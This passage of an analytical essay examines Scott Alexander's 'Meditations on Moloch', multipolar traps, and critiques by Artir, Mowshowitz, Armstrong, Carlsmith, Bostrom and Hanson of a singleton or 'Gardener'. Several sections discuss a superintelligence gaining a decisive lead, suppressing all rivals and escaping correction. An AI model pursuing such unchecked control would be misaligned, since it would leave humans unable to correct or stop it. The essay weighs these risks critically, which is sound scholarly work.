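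A person could also accept the whole argument and still not know what to do now, because a policy that will be necessary in ten thousand years may be impossible or harmful today. Bostrom thought near-term choices might matter, since an evolutionary process could be hard to stop once under way. In *Existential Risks* he wrote that this danger might require a coordinated global strategy, even more than nuclear weapons do. He suggested that governments gradually shift their security policy from national strength towards an international system that can prevent arms races and the spread of weapons of mass destruction, but he left open which policies would be most likely to achieve this.

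Assadi gives a reason to doubt that present efforts would achieve much. He measures the problem's tractability by the difference between the probability of losing what we value if nobody makes an effort and the probability if somebody does. The people most worried about competition tend to believe it has shaped history more than anyone's decisions have. If they are right, their own decisions are less likely to make a difference.

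## Scott Alexander's 2014 essay on competition and the Gardener

*Meditations on Moloch*, which Alexander posted on his blog on 30 July 2014, ends with a call to create a singleton, which he calls a Gardener. Bostrom's essay did not go as far as recommending one. Alexander argued through stories and examples, with very little mathematics, and drew heavily on both Bostrom and Hanson.

### A system nobody wants

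Moloch is an ancient god to whom parents were said to sacrifice their children. Allen Ginsberg, in a poem, gave the name to whatever fills the modern world with prisons, smokestacks and asylums. Many commentators take Ginsberg's Moloch to be capitalism. Alexander thought capitalism was only part of it, and used the name for any system that everyone inside hates but nobody inside can stop. He thought that picturing such a system as a person makes it easier to notice that it has no will and that nothing is in charge of it.

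Alexander imagines a country with two rules. Everyone must spend eight hours a day giving themselves strong electric shocks, and everyone must join in killing any person who breaks a rule, criticizes one or fails to enforce one. If people expect each other to enforce the rules, they will all obey to avoid being killed, even if nobody, including the leaders, likes the arrangement. They would be safe only if they all stopped together.

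Alexander then lists fourteen more cases, some real and some invented. In the first ten, competitors gain by giving something up, and eventually everyone has given it up.

| Example | How a competitor gains | What everyone ends up without |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Betraying a partner for a shorter sentence | The light sentences both would get by keeping quiet |
| Dollar auction, in which the runner-up also pays | Raising the bid to avoid paying for nothing | Far more money than the one-dollar prize |
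| Fish farms | Saving the cost of a filter | Clean water |
| Island rats | Spending more time looking for food | Art |
| Garment factories | Undercutting rivals on price | Decent wages and conditions |
| Families buying houses | Taking a second job to afford a good school district | Time with children and financial security |
| Early farming | Feeding more people from the same land | The easier life of foragers |
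| Arms races | Building weapons to deter neighbours | Money for health and schools |
| Cancer | Copying itself instead of serving the body | The body that all the cells need |
| Regions competing for business | Cutting taxes and regulations | Public revenue and legal protections |

Alexander calls these multipolar traps and draws a general rule from them. When people compete for one thing, someone eventually finds a way to get more of it by sacrificing something else. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the others must copy them or disappear. Once everyone has made the sacrifice, their relative positions are about the same as before, but they are all worse off. He expects this to continue until "human ingenuity cannot possibly figure out a way to make things any worse".

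Only some of the ten cases, such as cancer, are selection in the strict sense. Cancer cells that copy themselves become more numerous, without any foresight, until the immune system kills them or the body dies. The families choose to make their sacrifice because they can foresee the consequences of refusing. Cases like cancer are harder to escape, since people who understand a trap can sometimes bargain their way out of it.

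In the last four cases, something outside the competition, usually social stigma, keeps it from becoming so intense. The competitors don't sink to bare subsistence, but they can't fix obvious faults either. Employers look for degrees, so students seek them even though they may learn little. A scientist who adopts stricter statistics gets fewer striking results than colleagues who don't. Officials who oppose corporate subsidies, which Alexander put at around $100 billion a year in the United States, may lose campaign donations. 9% of Americans approved of Congress, but 62% of those who could name their own representative approved of that person, so each member had good reason to carry on as before.

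These four cases are good evidence that people often fail to coordinate, but much weaker evidence that competition will consume everything, because a badly run school system can stay bad for decades without getting worse.

### A thousand fish farms

The fish-farm story comes from *[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), a critique of libertarianism that Alexander wrote about five years before he reposted it. He warned that it no longer fully reflected his views, but in 2014 he said this example might be the core of his objection to libertarianism.

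A thousand farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1 a month, so if nobody cleans up, they all earn nothing. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each earns $700 a month.

Then a farmer called Steve disconnects his filter. He saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he earns $999, which is $299 more than before. The other 999 farms lose $1 each, which leaves the farms together $700 worse off. His neighbours see that he is earning more and start to disconnect their own filters.

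| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter | Total for the lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 | $700,000 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 | $699,300 |
| 300 | $700 | $400 | $490,000 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 | $420,000 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – | $0 |

Once more than 300 farms have disconnected their filters, even those farms earn less than the $700 that everyone earned at the start. But a farmer who reconnects alone loses another $299, no matter how many others have disconnected, so a farmer who cares only about profit would never want to do so.

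Steve now asks everyone to sign a pact. All but Mike sign, he earns $999 while the rest earn $699, and the pact soon falls apart. A contract that took effect only if all thousand farmers signed would remove Mike's reason to hold out, because he would end up with nothing if he refused. Somebody would still have to check the filters and punish anyone who switched one off.

In *[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, Steve solves the problem by declaring himself King of the Lake and threatening to use force against anyone without a filter. A fine of $300 a month would be enough. Dividing the lake into private plots would not help because waste drifts across the boundaries, whereas secure property rights could end Hanson's race to settle space.

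Alexander cites the cod fishery off Canada as evidence that people often fail to agree on their own. Fishermen heard warnings that the stock would collapse, but each expected competitors to catch whatever he left, and the stock did collapse. The example shows only that such pacts sometimes fail to form. The blog post *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume completely selfish behaviour.

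The king also creates a new problem, because he could keep $699 of each farm's $700 and still leave every farmer a dollar better off than before he took over, when they earned nothing. He could collect the money with the same force he uses to make people use filters.

### The rats who gave up art

The rats most closely resemble biological selection of the fourteen cases. Alexander imagines a few rats arriving on an island full of food, where they lounge about, eat and compose great works of art. Each has a dozen children, and within a few generations there are 10,000 rats, as many as the island can feed. From then on, part of every generation must die early. One sect gives up art to spend more time searching for food, and slightly fewer of its members die. After a while no rat makes art, and any sect that tries to revive it goes extinct within a few generations.

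Suppose the full island has 9,900 artists and 100 members of the sect, and members leave 5% more surviving young than artists do. Even if no artist ever decides to stop making art, the artists fall to half the population after about 94 generations and to less than one rat after about 283.

The artists would die out even if the rats understood the problem. Rat scientists might warn that the nuts are running out, and some sects might ration their nuts, but rats who ignored the warning would eat what the others had left and outnumber them. A sect that limited itself to two children per couple would disappear in the same way. If cannibalism gave some sect an advantage, the whole island would end up practising it.

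The result depends on the island being full and on art using resources without helping survival or reproduction. Alexander acknowledged that real evolution is not quite as harsh and meant the island as a simplified case to show the mechanism clearly.

### Why competition has not taken everything yet

If the rule always held, people would already be living like the rats at the end of the story. Alexander gives four reasons why they are not: spare resources, physical limits, the need to satisfy customers and voters, and coordination. He considers only coordination a good reason.

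Alexander thought that people today are living through a temporary period of plenty, which Hanson calls the "dream time", when they can spend their days on philosophy or music without losing everything to others who don't. He compared it to a dead whale on the sea floor. The first animals to find the whale have more food than they could want, but others arrive and breed until the carcass is gone.

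Physical limits can also make cruelty unprofitable. An owner who starved his slaves and kept them awake would get less work out of them. Alexander cites the historian John Moes, who argued that ancient slaveholders often paid slaves wages or let them earn their freedom, because an owner could rarely tell how hard a slave was trying. Slaves treated this way are a little better off than in the worst case, but they are still slaves. Reproduction has physical limits too, since a pregnancy takes nine months and a child needs years of care.

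The need to satisfy other people offers better protection. An Ethiopian coffee plantation in fierce competition with others still has to sell coffee that Americans like and offer jobs that Ethiopians will take. But if it finds a pesticide that makes customers sick without their knowing why, it can ignore their health. If a baby boom leaves five workers competing for every job, it can cut wages. And if neither the workers nor the customers care about a rare bird on the land, the market does not protect it.

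The plantation example also shows a benefit of competition. Plantations have to bid against each other for workers, whereas an owner with no rivals could offer much less. A world without competition would also lose this protection for workers.

Alexander uses "coordination" to mean agreements with some way to enforce them. Governments are the obvious example, but guilds, religions and students who shun cheats also enforce rules. People inside these institutions compete with one another for jobs and status, which weakens coordination. Politicians may know that long prison sentences do more harm than good and still keep them, because a single released prisoner who killed someone could end a politician's career.

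### What new technology would change

Alexander expected technology to weaken all of these restraints, because inventions give people new ways to trade something valuable for an advantage. The steam engine, for example, let people produce goods faster by polluting the air.

Drugs that replace sleep and devices that track runaways would remove some limits on how hard an owner could work slaves. Alexander took from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the idea that uploaded minds could copy themselves until they filled all the available hardware. This would remove the limit on reproduction and use up the spare resources.

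Robots would break the link between profit and human welfare. An employer need not satisfy workers once a machine does the job better and more cheaply, and people without wages stop mattering as customers. Alexander allowed that a very generous welfare system might prevent this, and that a few robot owners might do well.

Alexander also worried that appealing falsehoods would gain a growing advantage over the truth among voters, because researchers keep finding better methods of persuasion. Ideas spread when people want to believe them and pass them on, which is why chain letters and urban legends last even though they are neither true nor useful.

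One of his examples is more reassuring. The Quiverfull movement consists of Christians who believe God wants them to have as many children as possible. Its supporters calculate that if they start as 2% of the population and have eight children per couple while everyone else has two, they will be half the population within three generations. Their calculation is correct if the children stay in the movement, because the ratio of members to non-members then quadruples each generation and the members' share reaches about 57%.

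The supporters' own article says that 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults, although it predicts that Quiverfull families will keep more of theirs. If Quiverfull families also lost 80%, only 1.6 of each couple's eight children would remain, fewer than the two needed to replace their parents. Culture can therefore cancel a large advantage in birth rates, though the children of minds that copied themselves exactly might not rebel.

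Coordination is the one restraint on competition that technology could strengthen as well as weaken, because the internet helps people find each other and organize. But Alexander thought that coordination works only when those who coordinate hold more than half of the force. He worried that people were building untraceable ways to sell things, which no government could shut down even after a biological weapons disaster. Nobody could hold a superintelligence to an agreement if it was stronger than everyone else combined.

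Alexander thought that without an extraordinary effort, history would end in one of two ways. A superintelligence might turn the universe into something arbitrary, such as paper clips, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky feared. Or uploads might compete by editing themselves until they had removed even the desire for art and love. Alexander took this second outcome from Hanson's work, though Hanson did not regard it as a nightmare. The idea that competitors would finally give up consciousness too came from Bostrom.

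Only the upload economy really fits Alexander's rule. A machine that has defeated everyone and makes paper clips is under no competitive pressure to give anything up. It would be a singleton with a worthless goal, so the example is a warning about singletons as much as about competition.

Alexander also thought that competitors would not leave people "even one lousy galaxy". Bostrom had argued that even someone who wanted a superintelligence to use the universe for a supposedly higher good could set aside a small preserve for humans. Alexander answered that competition cannot produce such an arrangement, just as rats filling an island do not reserve a corner for artists. He was right that nobody would be there to set the preserve aside, but competitors may still leave what is not worth taking. The racers in Hanson's 1998 model, for example, leave behind most of the matter and starlight they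 pass.

### Tyranny, obedience and walls

The king of the lake suggests an argument for monarchy that Alexander thought people dismiss unfairly. Elected politicians have to compete for votes and money, but an absolute monarch has already won every competition, so nothing forces him to sacrifice what he values. But everyone then depends on one person's whims. Alexander called the trade-off between central authority and freedom "a really hard problem", because with central authority "you risk Stalin", while freedom leaves people in every competitive trap.

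Real monarchs do not fit this description very well. A king who loses the support of his generals and officials is likely to lose his throne, so he never stops competing and may sacrifice a good deal to stay in power. The argument only works for a ruler whom nobody could replace.

Other writers had responded to the same pressures by recommending obedience. The philosopher Nick Land calls the laws that determine which societies survive "Gnon", a rearranged abbreviation of "Nature and Nature's God". According to Alexander, Land argued that people should obey these laws because societies that defy them, for example by supporting people who could not survive alone, decline and fall.

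Alexander replied that conforming brings no lasting safety. A society that gives something up to stay competitive may soon face a rival that has given up more. He also thought Land had overlooked the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal. If the thesis is right, the winner of a long competition could be extremely intelligent and still care about nothing worthwhile.

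The first reply works against people who conform because they hope to survive, but not against someone who welcomes whatever wins, which is how Alexander describes Land. Carlsmith answers that position more directly by asking whether someone who holds it would still welcome a winner that put people in prison camps, or a blight of self-copying goo. He adds that anyone who just wants to side with the eventual winner should side with empty space, because that is where physics is heading. He thinks very few people who want to speed up technology would go as far as Land.

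Another writer, Warg Franklin, wanted to protect a community behind a wall. The community would have a strong central authority and binding traditions, and would keep capitalism, war, evolution and the spread of harmful ideas under control. Alexander agreed with almost all of Franklin's diagnosis but objected that everyone outside would go on competing. Foreign armies, diseases, ideas or cheaper goods could then destroy the community unless it spent more and more on its wall or became more like its rivals. Bostrom saw the same difficulty for any society that restrains itself alone.

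### A Gardener over the whole universe

Alexander concluded that the only way to keep competition from eroding everything people value is to "install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values". If no barrier can keep competitors out, the remaining option is to have no competitors outside it. He treats a garden as the opposite of a trap, because one gardener decides what grows where and removes whatever does not belong.

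Alexander thought this was achievable because of another argument in *Superintelligence*. People might build a machine smarter than themselves, which could design a still smarter one, and so on. If this went fast enough, one system could get far enough ahead to suppress all rivals permanently. If several systems were likely to advance this way at the same time, he thought, people would be doomed. He did not ask to rule the universe himself, but he wanted humans, or something that respects humans, to rule it.

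Carlsmith identifies the Gardener with Bostrom's singleton. He notes that Alexander calls the choice between tyranny and traps a hard problem but then seems to pick a side. In Carlsmith's words, Alexander "will risk Stalin, at least substantially". Alexander could reply that a ruler who shared human values would be nothing like Stalin, which is true by definition but does not make such a ruler easier to produce. A Gardener who turned out badly would also have no rivals. Hanson, whose comment on the essay appears in *Earth a Status Report*, warns that competition at the largest scales has so far been the only robust remedy for systems that rot.

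Alexander's conclusion is much stronger than Bostrom's. Bostrom argued that a singleton might be necessary under certain conditions, and left open what anyone should do about it. Alexander wrote that the Gardener was the only way to keep competition from eroding human values, and that defeating competition was "a pretty high priority". His Gardener would also optimize for human values and rule the entire universe, neither of which a singleton has to do.

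The examples alone do not support a conclusion this strong. The king of the lake only needs to enforce one rule about filters. He does not have to know what the farmers value, and they can keep competing over the price and quality of their fish. An authority that stopped countries from attacking each other could end arms races while leaving their schools and religions alone. Most of the first ten cases call for a narrow rule that covers every competitor, and an authority could enforce such a rule without choosing an overall goal for everyone.

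Alexander moves from the king to the Gardener because he believes technology will keep producing new traps. If they appeared faster than anyone could write rules against them, a ruler who understood what people value and could act on it directly would have an advantage. But Alexander does not compare that ruler with an authority that had narrower powers and added rules as they became necessary.

Near the end of the essay, Alexander offers a reason for hope that fits awkwardly with the rest. He borrows the name Elua from a series of fantasy novels for a god of art, love and kindness, and observes that this apparently weak god has survived while his enemies keep meeting with "unfortunate accidents". Carlsmith points out that if goodness is just one goal among many, it is unclear why it would have such an advantage. Kindness may have lasted because it helps people work together, in which case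 competition is less destructive than Alexander's rule implies. Or it may have lasted only because people have had plenty to eat.

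## Whether competition must destroy other values, and whether a Gardener is safer

If competitors always gave up whatever they could trade for an advantage, the world should look much worse than it does. Some critics of Alexander's essay make this point case by case. Others share his fear of competition but doubt that a ruler over the universe would be safer.

### How the cases turn out in practice

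*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, by a blogger writing as Artir on Nintil, goes through the essay almost paragraph by paragraph. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019) answers most of the essay's fourteen cases in a line each. Both find that people usually stop well short of the worst outcome.

| Case | Mowshowitz | Artir |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Repeated versions often end in cooperation | Real prisoners often cooperate |
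| Dollar auction | Such auctions are rare | One person can explain the trap to the other bidders |
| Low wages | Few employers pay the legal minimum | Firms that drive people too hard run out of willing workers |
| Arms races | Most military budgets hold steady at a reasonable share of the economy | Weak countries live unharmed beside strong ones |
| Cancer | Most people die of something else | A cell that kills its body dies too |
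| Regions competing for business | Local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike | Pollution rules show no race to the bottom, though labour rules in some countries do |

Not all of these replies work. Artir's answer on cancer would reassure us only if cells could foresee the body's death, and they can't. He also concedes much of Alexander's argument about education and science.

Artir proposes a way out of the country of compulsory electric shocks. Someone tells their family over dinner that the system is nonsense. Nobody at the table expects relatives to kill each other, so they all admit that they agree. They then talk to trusted friends, and the agreement spreads until nobody enforces the rules. This is plausible, but it requires a lot of trust. If each conversation carried a 1% risk of betrayal, the movement would have only about a 37% chance of surviving its first hundred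 conversations.

### Slightly unselfish farmers

Artir thinks Alexander's pessimism depends on treating people as 100% selfish, and that lowering this to 95% would basically be enough to change the outcome. Artir doesn't define the percentages. On one reading, a 95% selfish farmer values a dollar earned by somebody else at five cents.

On Alexander's lake of a thousand fish farms, that farmer would still disconnect his filter. The filter costs him $300 a month and saves each of the thousand farms, including his own, $1. He values the other farms' $999 at about $50, so the filter is worth only about $51 to him. He would run it voluntarily only if he valued other people's dollars at at least about 30 cents each.

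But the 95% selfish farmer would pay about $36 a month to make Steve, the farmer who cheats, reconnect his filter, even after allowing for the $299 that Steve would lose. A completely selfish neighbour would pay at most $1. If an inspector cost less than $36 a month, one 95% selfish farmer would hire him without waiting for others to contribute. So a little goodwill can make people willing to enforce rules even if it doesn't make them behave well. Artir's own solution for the lake is the all-or-nothing contract, backed by a court.

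Competition can also select against goodwill. The farmer who pays the inspector is up to $36 a month poorer than neighbours who leave the payment to him. If the richest farms expand and buy up the others, farmers like him will become rarer unless they reward one another. Alexander's argument is about whether Artir's 5%, which describes people now, would last.

### Perfect competition and the long run

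Mowshowitz traces the despair to a hidden assumption of perfect competition, which economists define as a market with many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and exit, and complete information. Such a market forces the price down to the cost of producing one more unit, so a firm has nothing to spare for anything that doesn't help it sell. Few real markets come close to meeting these conditions.

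Competitors can also stop fighting. Artir's example is PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com, which competed so hard that many PayPal staff worked 100-hour weeks. In early 2000 both companies feared a financial crash more than each other, and they agreed to merge on equal terms.

Alexander could accept nearly all of this. His essay gives four reasons why competition has not yet destroyed all other values, and he expected most of them to weaken. Evidence from a rich and fast-changing century can't settle whether they will. By the arithmetic given earlier, a handicap that is fatal in the long run may barely show after a hundred years.

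Mowshowitz has better evidence from before the modern period of plenty, when people already had much that they valued. In the earlier calculation for Alexander's island, the rats that made art died out after about 283 generations, which would be about 7,000 years at 25 years per human generation. Some human populations have been farming for longer than that. Most of those farmers lived close to subsistence, and their descendants still make music. Music therefore can't have harmed their chances of surviving and reproducing nearly as much as art harmed the rats', unless it also had benefits that offset the harm or people kept learning it from others.

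There is a similar dispute over Thomas Malthus's argument that population would outgrow its food supply. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* accepts that his conclusion follows if population grows exponentially, resources grow only linearly and the process runs for long enough, but objects to assuming those premises. Alexander's argument also needs premises that hold for a very long time, in particular that there is always a further sacrifice that gives an advantage.

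### When winning requires the thing people value

Neither critic gives a general account of when competition destroys a value and when it protects one. Stuart Armstrong begins one in his blog post *Moloch*. He was considering a research project on the subject at the Future of Humanity Institute, and jokingly suggested calling it "how to avoid stable value-losing civilization attractors".

Armstrong separates competitions by whether success on one measure can make up for failure on another. Political parties, for example, win votes partly through appearance and partly through substance. A party that can win on either one can neglect the other completely, but a party that needs both, because different voters insist on different things, must supply at least some of each.

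Whether competition destroys other values depends mostly on what it takes to win. Suppose a party has 100 units of effort, and a unit spent on appearance attracts two votes while a unit spent on substance attracts one. If the votes simply add up, the party does best by spending all 100 units on appearance, for 200 votes. If its total is instead limited by whichever of the two attracts fewer votes, it does best with about 33 units on appearance and 67 on substance. Fiercer competition would then push parties towards that split.

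This also clarifies Alexander's fear of technology. An employer who needs both profit and willing workers has to treat the workers tolerably, but robots would remove the second requirement. Armstrong points out that technology can also add requirements. If customers learn that a coffee plantation's pesticide is making them sick, the plantation has to take their health into account again, and progress tends to spread such information. But companies can sometimes keep their customers from finding out. A reader replied that the American food industry had lobbied for laws to stop activists from filming how it treats animals.

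Armstrong applied the same thinking to uploads. Engineers might harmlessly copy useful parts of an uploaded mind and connect them into workers that were clearly not conscious. Humans and whole uploads could own these workers and live on the proceeds. The technology is almost the same as in Bostrom's outsourcing scenario, but here somebody is left to enjoy the wealth. Armstrong thought a small amount of coordination might be enough to reach this better outcome. That coordination would have to include secure property rights, since owners who spent their income on living well would otherwise be tempting targets.

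### Alexander's later, softer picture

In his later fable *The Goddess of Everything Else*, Alexander describes how competition can produce cooperation. The Goddess of Cancer orders all living things to kill, consume, multiply and conquer. Her rival persuades them to cooperate without asking them to disobey. She shows single cells that they will multiply faster if they join into bodies. Later she leads animals into packs and hives, and shows chieftains that peace and trade will enlarge their empires. Cooperation survives even though tumours, cheats and wars keep breaking out.

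One reader objected that the story ends up following a single species and ignores what happened to the others as that species spread. The ending also retreats from the Gardener less than it seems to, because the goddess promises a galaxy of free and varied beings "ruled over by omnibenevolent angels".

*Studies On Slack* (2020) turns the fable into an argument. Alexander uses "slack" to mean the absence of competition, and explains how a group can create some for its members. Foxes that breed too fast eat all the rabbits and then starve, but a fox that holds back leaves fewer descendants, so foxes never evolve restraint. Cells in a body do show restraint, because they share a set of genes and their body competes with other bodies. A body that cannot suppress cancer is likely to lose. Similarly, societies that prevent theft and murder tend to beat societies that don't.

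Companies also need cooperation among their staff. Alexander cites the retailer Sears, whose chief executive Eddie Lampert split it into departments that had to buy services from each other. The arrangement worked very badly and contributed to the company's collapse.

Slack can even help produce better competitors. Alexander imagines animals that can evolve eyes only in three steps. Each step raises the amount of food they need by 1%, and the eye is useless until all three are complete. Animals with one part of an eye always die out under perfect competition, but if competition is weaker, some survive long enough for their descendants to evolve the rest. A reader objected that evolution can change an animal in hundreds of thousands of ways at every step, so slack would almost never lead to an eye unless partial eyes gave small benefits that selection could favor.

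These ideas weaken Alexander's 2014 argument against walled communities. A community may be stronger because it limits competition among its members, so it need not lose to outsiders. But outside competition preserves only the kinds of restraint that help the group win. Universities under such pressure would keep tenure if it led to better research, whether or not professors enjoyed it.

Selection between groups can also produce nasty surprises. In an experiment Alexander describes, scientists divided insects into groups and killed any group that grew too large, hoping the insects would evolve smaller families. Instead, the insects began eating each other's young.

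Alexander's claim is too strong as a general rule. Competition removes a value only if upholding it is a handicap, competitors can win without it, and they go unrestrained for long enough. Uploads that copy and edit themselves might meet all three conditions, and the critics do little to dispute this. Artir sets uploads and badly designed superintelligence aside as unsolved problems. Mowshowitz concedes that his optimism "won't cut it against an AGI" (artificial general intelligence) or any other extremely powerful optimizer. Alexander's forecast for such minds remains a serious possibility, but the examples of fish farms and garment factories do little to support it.

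### How much risk a Gardener is worth

In *When "yang" goes wrong*, Carlsmith examines the step from distrusting competition to wanting to control everything. He lists empirical questions that Alexander skips: how uncompetitive different kinds of goodness are, even in the limit; how much minds smarter than ours would coordinate by default; and where our actual markets and technology would lead if nobody steered them. He doesn't try to settle how much risk of a Stalin is worth taking to get a Gardener.

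Shulman's Eudaimonians might lose only a trillionth of their speed, which bears on whether competition must destroy goodness. Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky generally expects sufficiently rational agents to avoid multipolar traps. If Yudkowsky is right, a society of very intelligent minds might not need a Gardener to stop its members from racing. Humans might still do badly, because minds that can bargain with each other have no obvious reason to include anyone weaker.

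The answers affect how much risk is worth taking to install a Gardener. Suppose a Gardener who shares human values is worth 100 and an empty universe is worth 0. The table shows how likely a Gardener must be to share human values before installing one has a higher expected value than leaving competition alone.

| Value that competition would leave | If a bad Gardener is worth 0 | If a bad Gardener is worth −100 |
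|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any chance at all | More than 50% |
| 30 | More than 30% | More than 65% |
| 60 | More than 60% | More than 80% |

Alexander's essay belongs in the top row of the table. Someone who is sure that competition will leave nothing of value should accept almost any gamble on a Gardener, unless the result could be worse than nothing. The evidence against his general rule is a reason to consider the lower rows, where the odds of a good outcome must be much better to justify the gamble. A human tyrant might score above zero, because people under Stalin still had friends and music. A machine whose only goal was to make paper clips would score zero, and one that kept people alive to suffer would score far below zero.

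### Where distrust leads

Carlsmith is most interested in the pattern of thought behind the Gardener. He uses "deep atheism" to mean a fundamental mistrust of nature and of intelligence as such. Alexander extends this mistrust to uncoordinated competition, including evolution, free markets and any order that nobody planned. A person who trusts none of these has a strong reason to want someone in charge of them. But other people are also outside that person's control and may have different values, so the safest ruler appears to be oneself or somebody with the same values.

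In its simplest form, this outlook treats every agent as a set of goals with some amount of power. Carlsmith points out that the usual complaints about a dangerous AI then apply to its opponents too. The AI wants to use all the galaxies for its own purposes, and so does someone who hopes to fill them with happy people. Yudkowsky objects to the AI's goals, not to its wanting all the galaxies. On this view, Alexander's Gardener would differ from a paper-clip maker only in its goals.

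Carlsmith accepts that seeking power can be justified, since people needed power to cure diseases and defeat the Nazis. He supports banning bioweapons in basements and regulating nuclear weapons, and he would apply the same reasoning to AI if it holds there. He also shares much of the underlying distrust. But he worries that thinking only in terms of goals and power makes it easy to overlook what people have learned from tyranny, including the case for pluralism, individual rights, and checks and balances.

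Some of those lessons might not apply to a superintelligent ruler. Planners have damaged cities and economies partly because they did not know enough, and a much more intelligent planner might know enough. Other lessons concern rulers who use power for themselves. Greater intelligence would not stop them from doing so and would make them more effective at it.

Carlsmith also questions whether every capable mind would want total control. An agent that gains less and less from each additional galaxy has little reason to fight for the last one, and an agent with short-term goals cares about power only for a short time. He distinguishes accepting power that is freely and legitimately offered from actively trying to become a dictator. Alexander wrote that he would not object if somebody offered him the universe, which is only acceptance, but his wish for humans to defeat the universe's "current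 rulers" and take their place goes further.

Distrust of competition justifies each restriction whose benefits outweigh its dangers, but it does not by itself require total control. It leads to a Gardener only if one also believes that any competition left alone will eventually destroy everything else, as Alexander believed of rivals outside a walled community.

Still, it may be hard to keep an authority's powers as narrow as its purpose. Yudkowsky thinks someone must use AI to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example of roughly how much power this would take is burning all the GPUs, the chips that run most AI, though he doesn't advocate doing so. Carlsmith asks what else somebody with that much power could do. The king of the lake needs only one rule about filters, but a force able to impose one rule on every country could probably impose others.

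### Whether any ruler stands outside competition

Several of Alexander's readers objected that even an absolute monarch has to compete for the support of generals and officials. One cited *The Dictator's Handbook*, which argues that dictators and elected leaders differ mainly in how many people they have to satisfy.

Suppose a ruler has a million dollars to spend on staying in power. If he depends on 100 generals and officials, he can give each $10,000. If he depends on 500,000 voters, he has only $2 for each and may do better to build a road they can all use. A dictator still competes, but for the loyalty of a small group that gains little from good government. Even Stalin needed the army and the party elite. Artir adds that monarchs compete with other monarchs, so the argument works at best for a monarch of the whole world.

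A superintelligent machine could escape much of this. It might run its own weapons, factories and accounts, so it would not need to bribe generals. But a Gardener ruling the entire universe would need agents in distant places, and a signal takes about 100,000 years to cross a galaxy like ours. Those agents would have to make their own decisions, and some might start to favour their own growth. Shulman's error-checking would help keep copies identical, but bodies still get cancer even though they use a similar method and their cells start with the same genes.

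The machine's makers would also face competition while building it. If several groups were racing to finish first, each could save time by checking its machine's goals less carefully. The winning machine would escape competition only after the race, and it would keep whatever goals it had acquired during the race.

The objection is therefore strong against kings but only partial against machines. A king's dependence on others protects his subjects a little, because generals can refuse orders and officials can change sides. A machine that needed no supporters would fit Alexander's argument far better than any monarch, but if its goals were wrong, nobody could block it by refusing orders. Alexander may be right that a ruler could stand outside competition and protect what people value, but he gives no comparable reason to expect that the ruler who gained that position would want to.

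## How Bostrom and Hanson weighed the dangers of a singleton

Bostrom wrote *What is a Singleton?* in 2005, nine years before Alexander's essay, and published it in a journal the following year. He listed the dangers of a singleton, including bad rulers, right after its benefits, one of which he drew from Hanson's model of space settlement. Hanson came to expect a strong world government, but thought the drawbacks of using one to stop evolution would outweigh the benefits.

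### Four benefits, only one of them about evolution

Bostrom named four problems that a world with many independent powers might be unable to solve. They call for quite different kinds of control.

| Problem | What could go wrong | What a singleton would have to control |
|---|---|---|
| Arms races | Vast destruction or extinction, and heavy costs even without a war | The most dangerous weapons |
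| A race to settle space | Settlers burn up the cosmic commons, as in Hanson's model | Who settles where, across many light-years |
| Extreme inequality | One state, group or person gains a decisive technological lead and uses it against everyone else | The decisive technology, or the wealth it produces |
| Undesirable evolution | Competition leads to a dystopia | How fast different kinds of minds multiply |

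Bostrom spelled out the remedy only for evolution, saying that a singleton would deliberately reshape the fitness function. The other entries in the last column are roughly the minimum needed to solve each problem.

Inequality is an odd item on the list, because whoever gained such a lead might form a singleton. Bostrom argued that a singleton created beforehand could share the benefits more fairly. This argument supports one singleton as protection against another, so its strength depends heavily on who sets up the first one and on what terms.

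Someone who expects music and friendship to remain useful forever could still want a singleton to prevent nuclear war. But the danger of war doesn't strengthen the evolutionary argument, and a treaty that ended arms races wouldn't affect evolutionary competition.

Bostrom offered these benefits as a reason to favour a singleton "of a good type". Later in the note, he predicted that a singleton is more likely than not to form, which a person could believe and find alarming. If some singleton is likely to form whatever anyone does, influencing which kind forms becomes more important, and asking whether the world would be better off without one becomes less useful.

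### When no rival can correct a mistake

Bostrom worried mainly that a singleton might turn out badly. This can happen to a state too, but with a singleton it would happen to the whole civilization.

This concentration does not by itself raise the expected number of people living under bad government. If each of a hundred equally populous states has a 1% chance of turning bad, on average 1% of people will live in a bad state. A singleton with the same 1% chance gives the same average, but the harm falls on everyone or on no one. This all-or-nothing risk is much worse if a bad singleton could do something that a single bad state could not, such as end civilization.

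Losing outside rivals does raise the average danger. Bostrom described several ways rivals limit the damage a bad state can do. Other states may overtake or invade it, and some of its people may leave. Those who stay may get inventions made elsewhere, and reformers can copy more successful societies. None of this would help the subjects of a bad singleton.

Suppose that in any century a good government has a 1% chance of turning bad, and a bad one has a 50% chance of recovering. In the long run, the government will be bad about 2% of the time. If the chance of recovery falls to 1%, it will be bad half the time. If a bad government can never recover, a good one has about a 63% chance of turning bad within 10,000 years and staying that way.

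The evolutionary argument requires a singleton to last much longer than that. To have a 90% chance of staying good for a million years without ever needing to recover, a singleton could have only about a one in 95,000 chance of turning bad in each century. Bostrom thought a singleton might remain stable forever by using surveillance, mind control and other security technologies to prevent internal challenges. Those technologies would work equally well for a bad singleton against people trying to reform it.

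Bostrom suggested that a good singleton could reduce the danger by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within it. He also warned against picturing every singleton as a huge human bureaucracy that is rigid, unimaginative and eager to expand its powers. A superintelligent one might use evolutionary algorithms to make its population more diverse, if diversity helped it achieve its goals.

Variety inside a singleton would help its provinces learn from each other, but it would not remove a bad authority at the top. Removing one would require an internal procedure, such as elections, that still worked after the authority had turned bad.

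Bostrom also thought that some singletons would add layers of bureaucracy, and that the resulting inefficiency could be larger or smaller than the gains from coordination. He thought creating a singleton could be dangerous, especially if a single nation tried to do it by force while its opponents were still powerful, but that trying to prevent one could be dangerous too.

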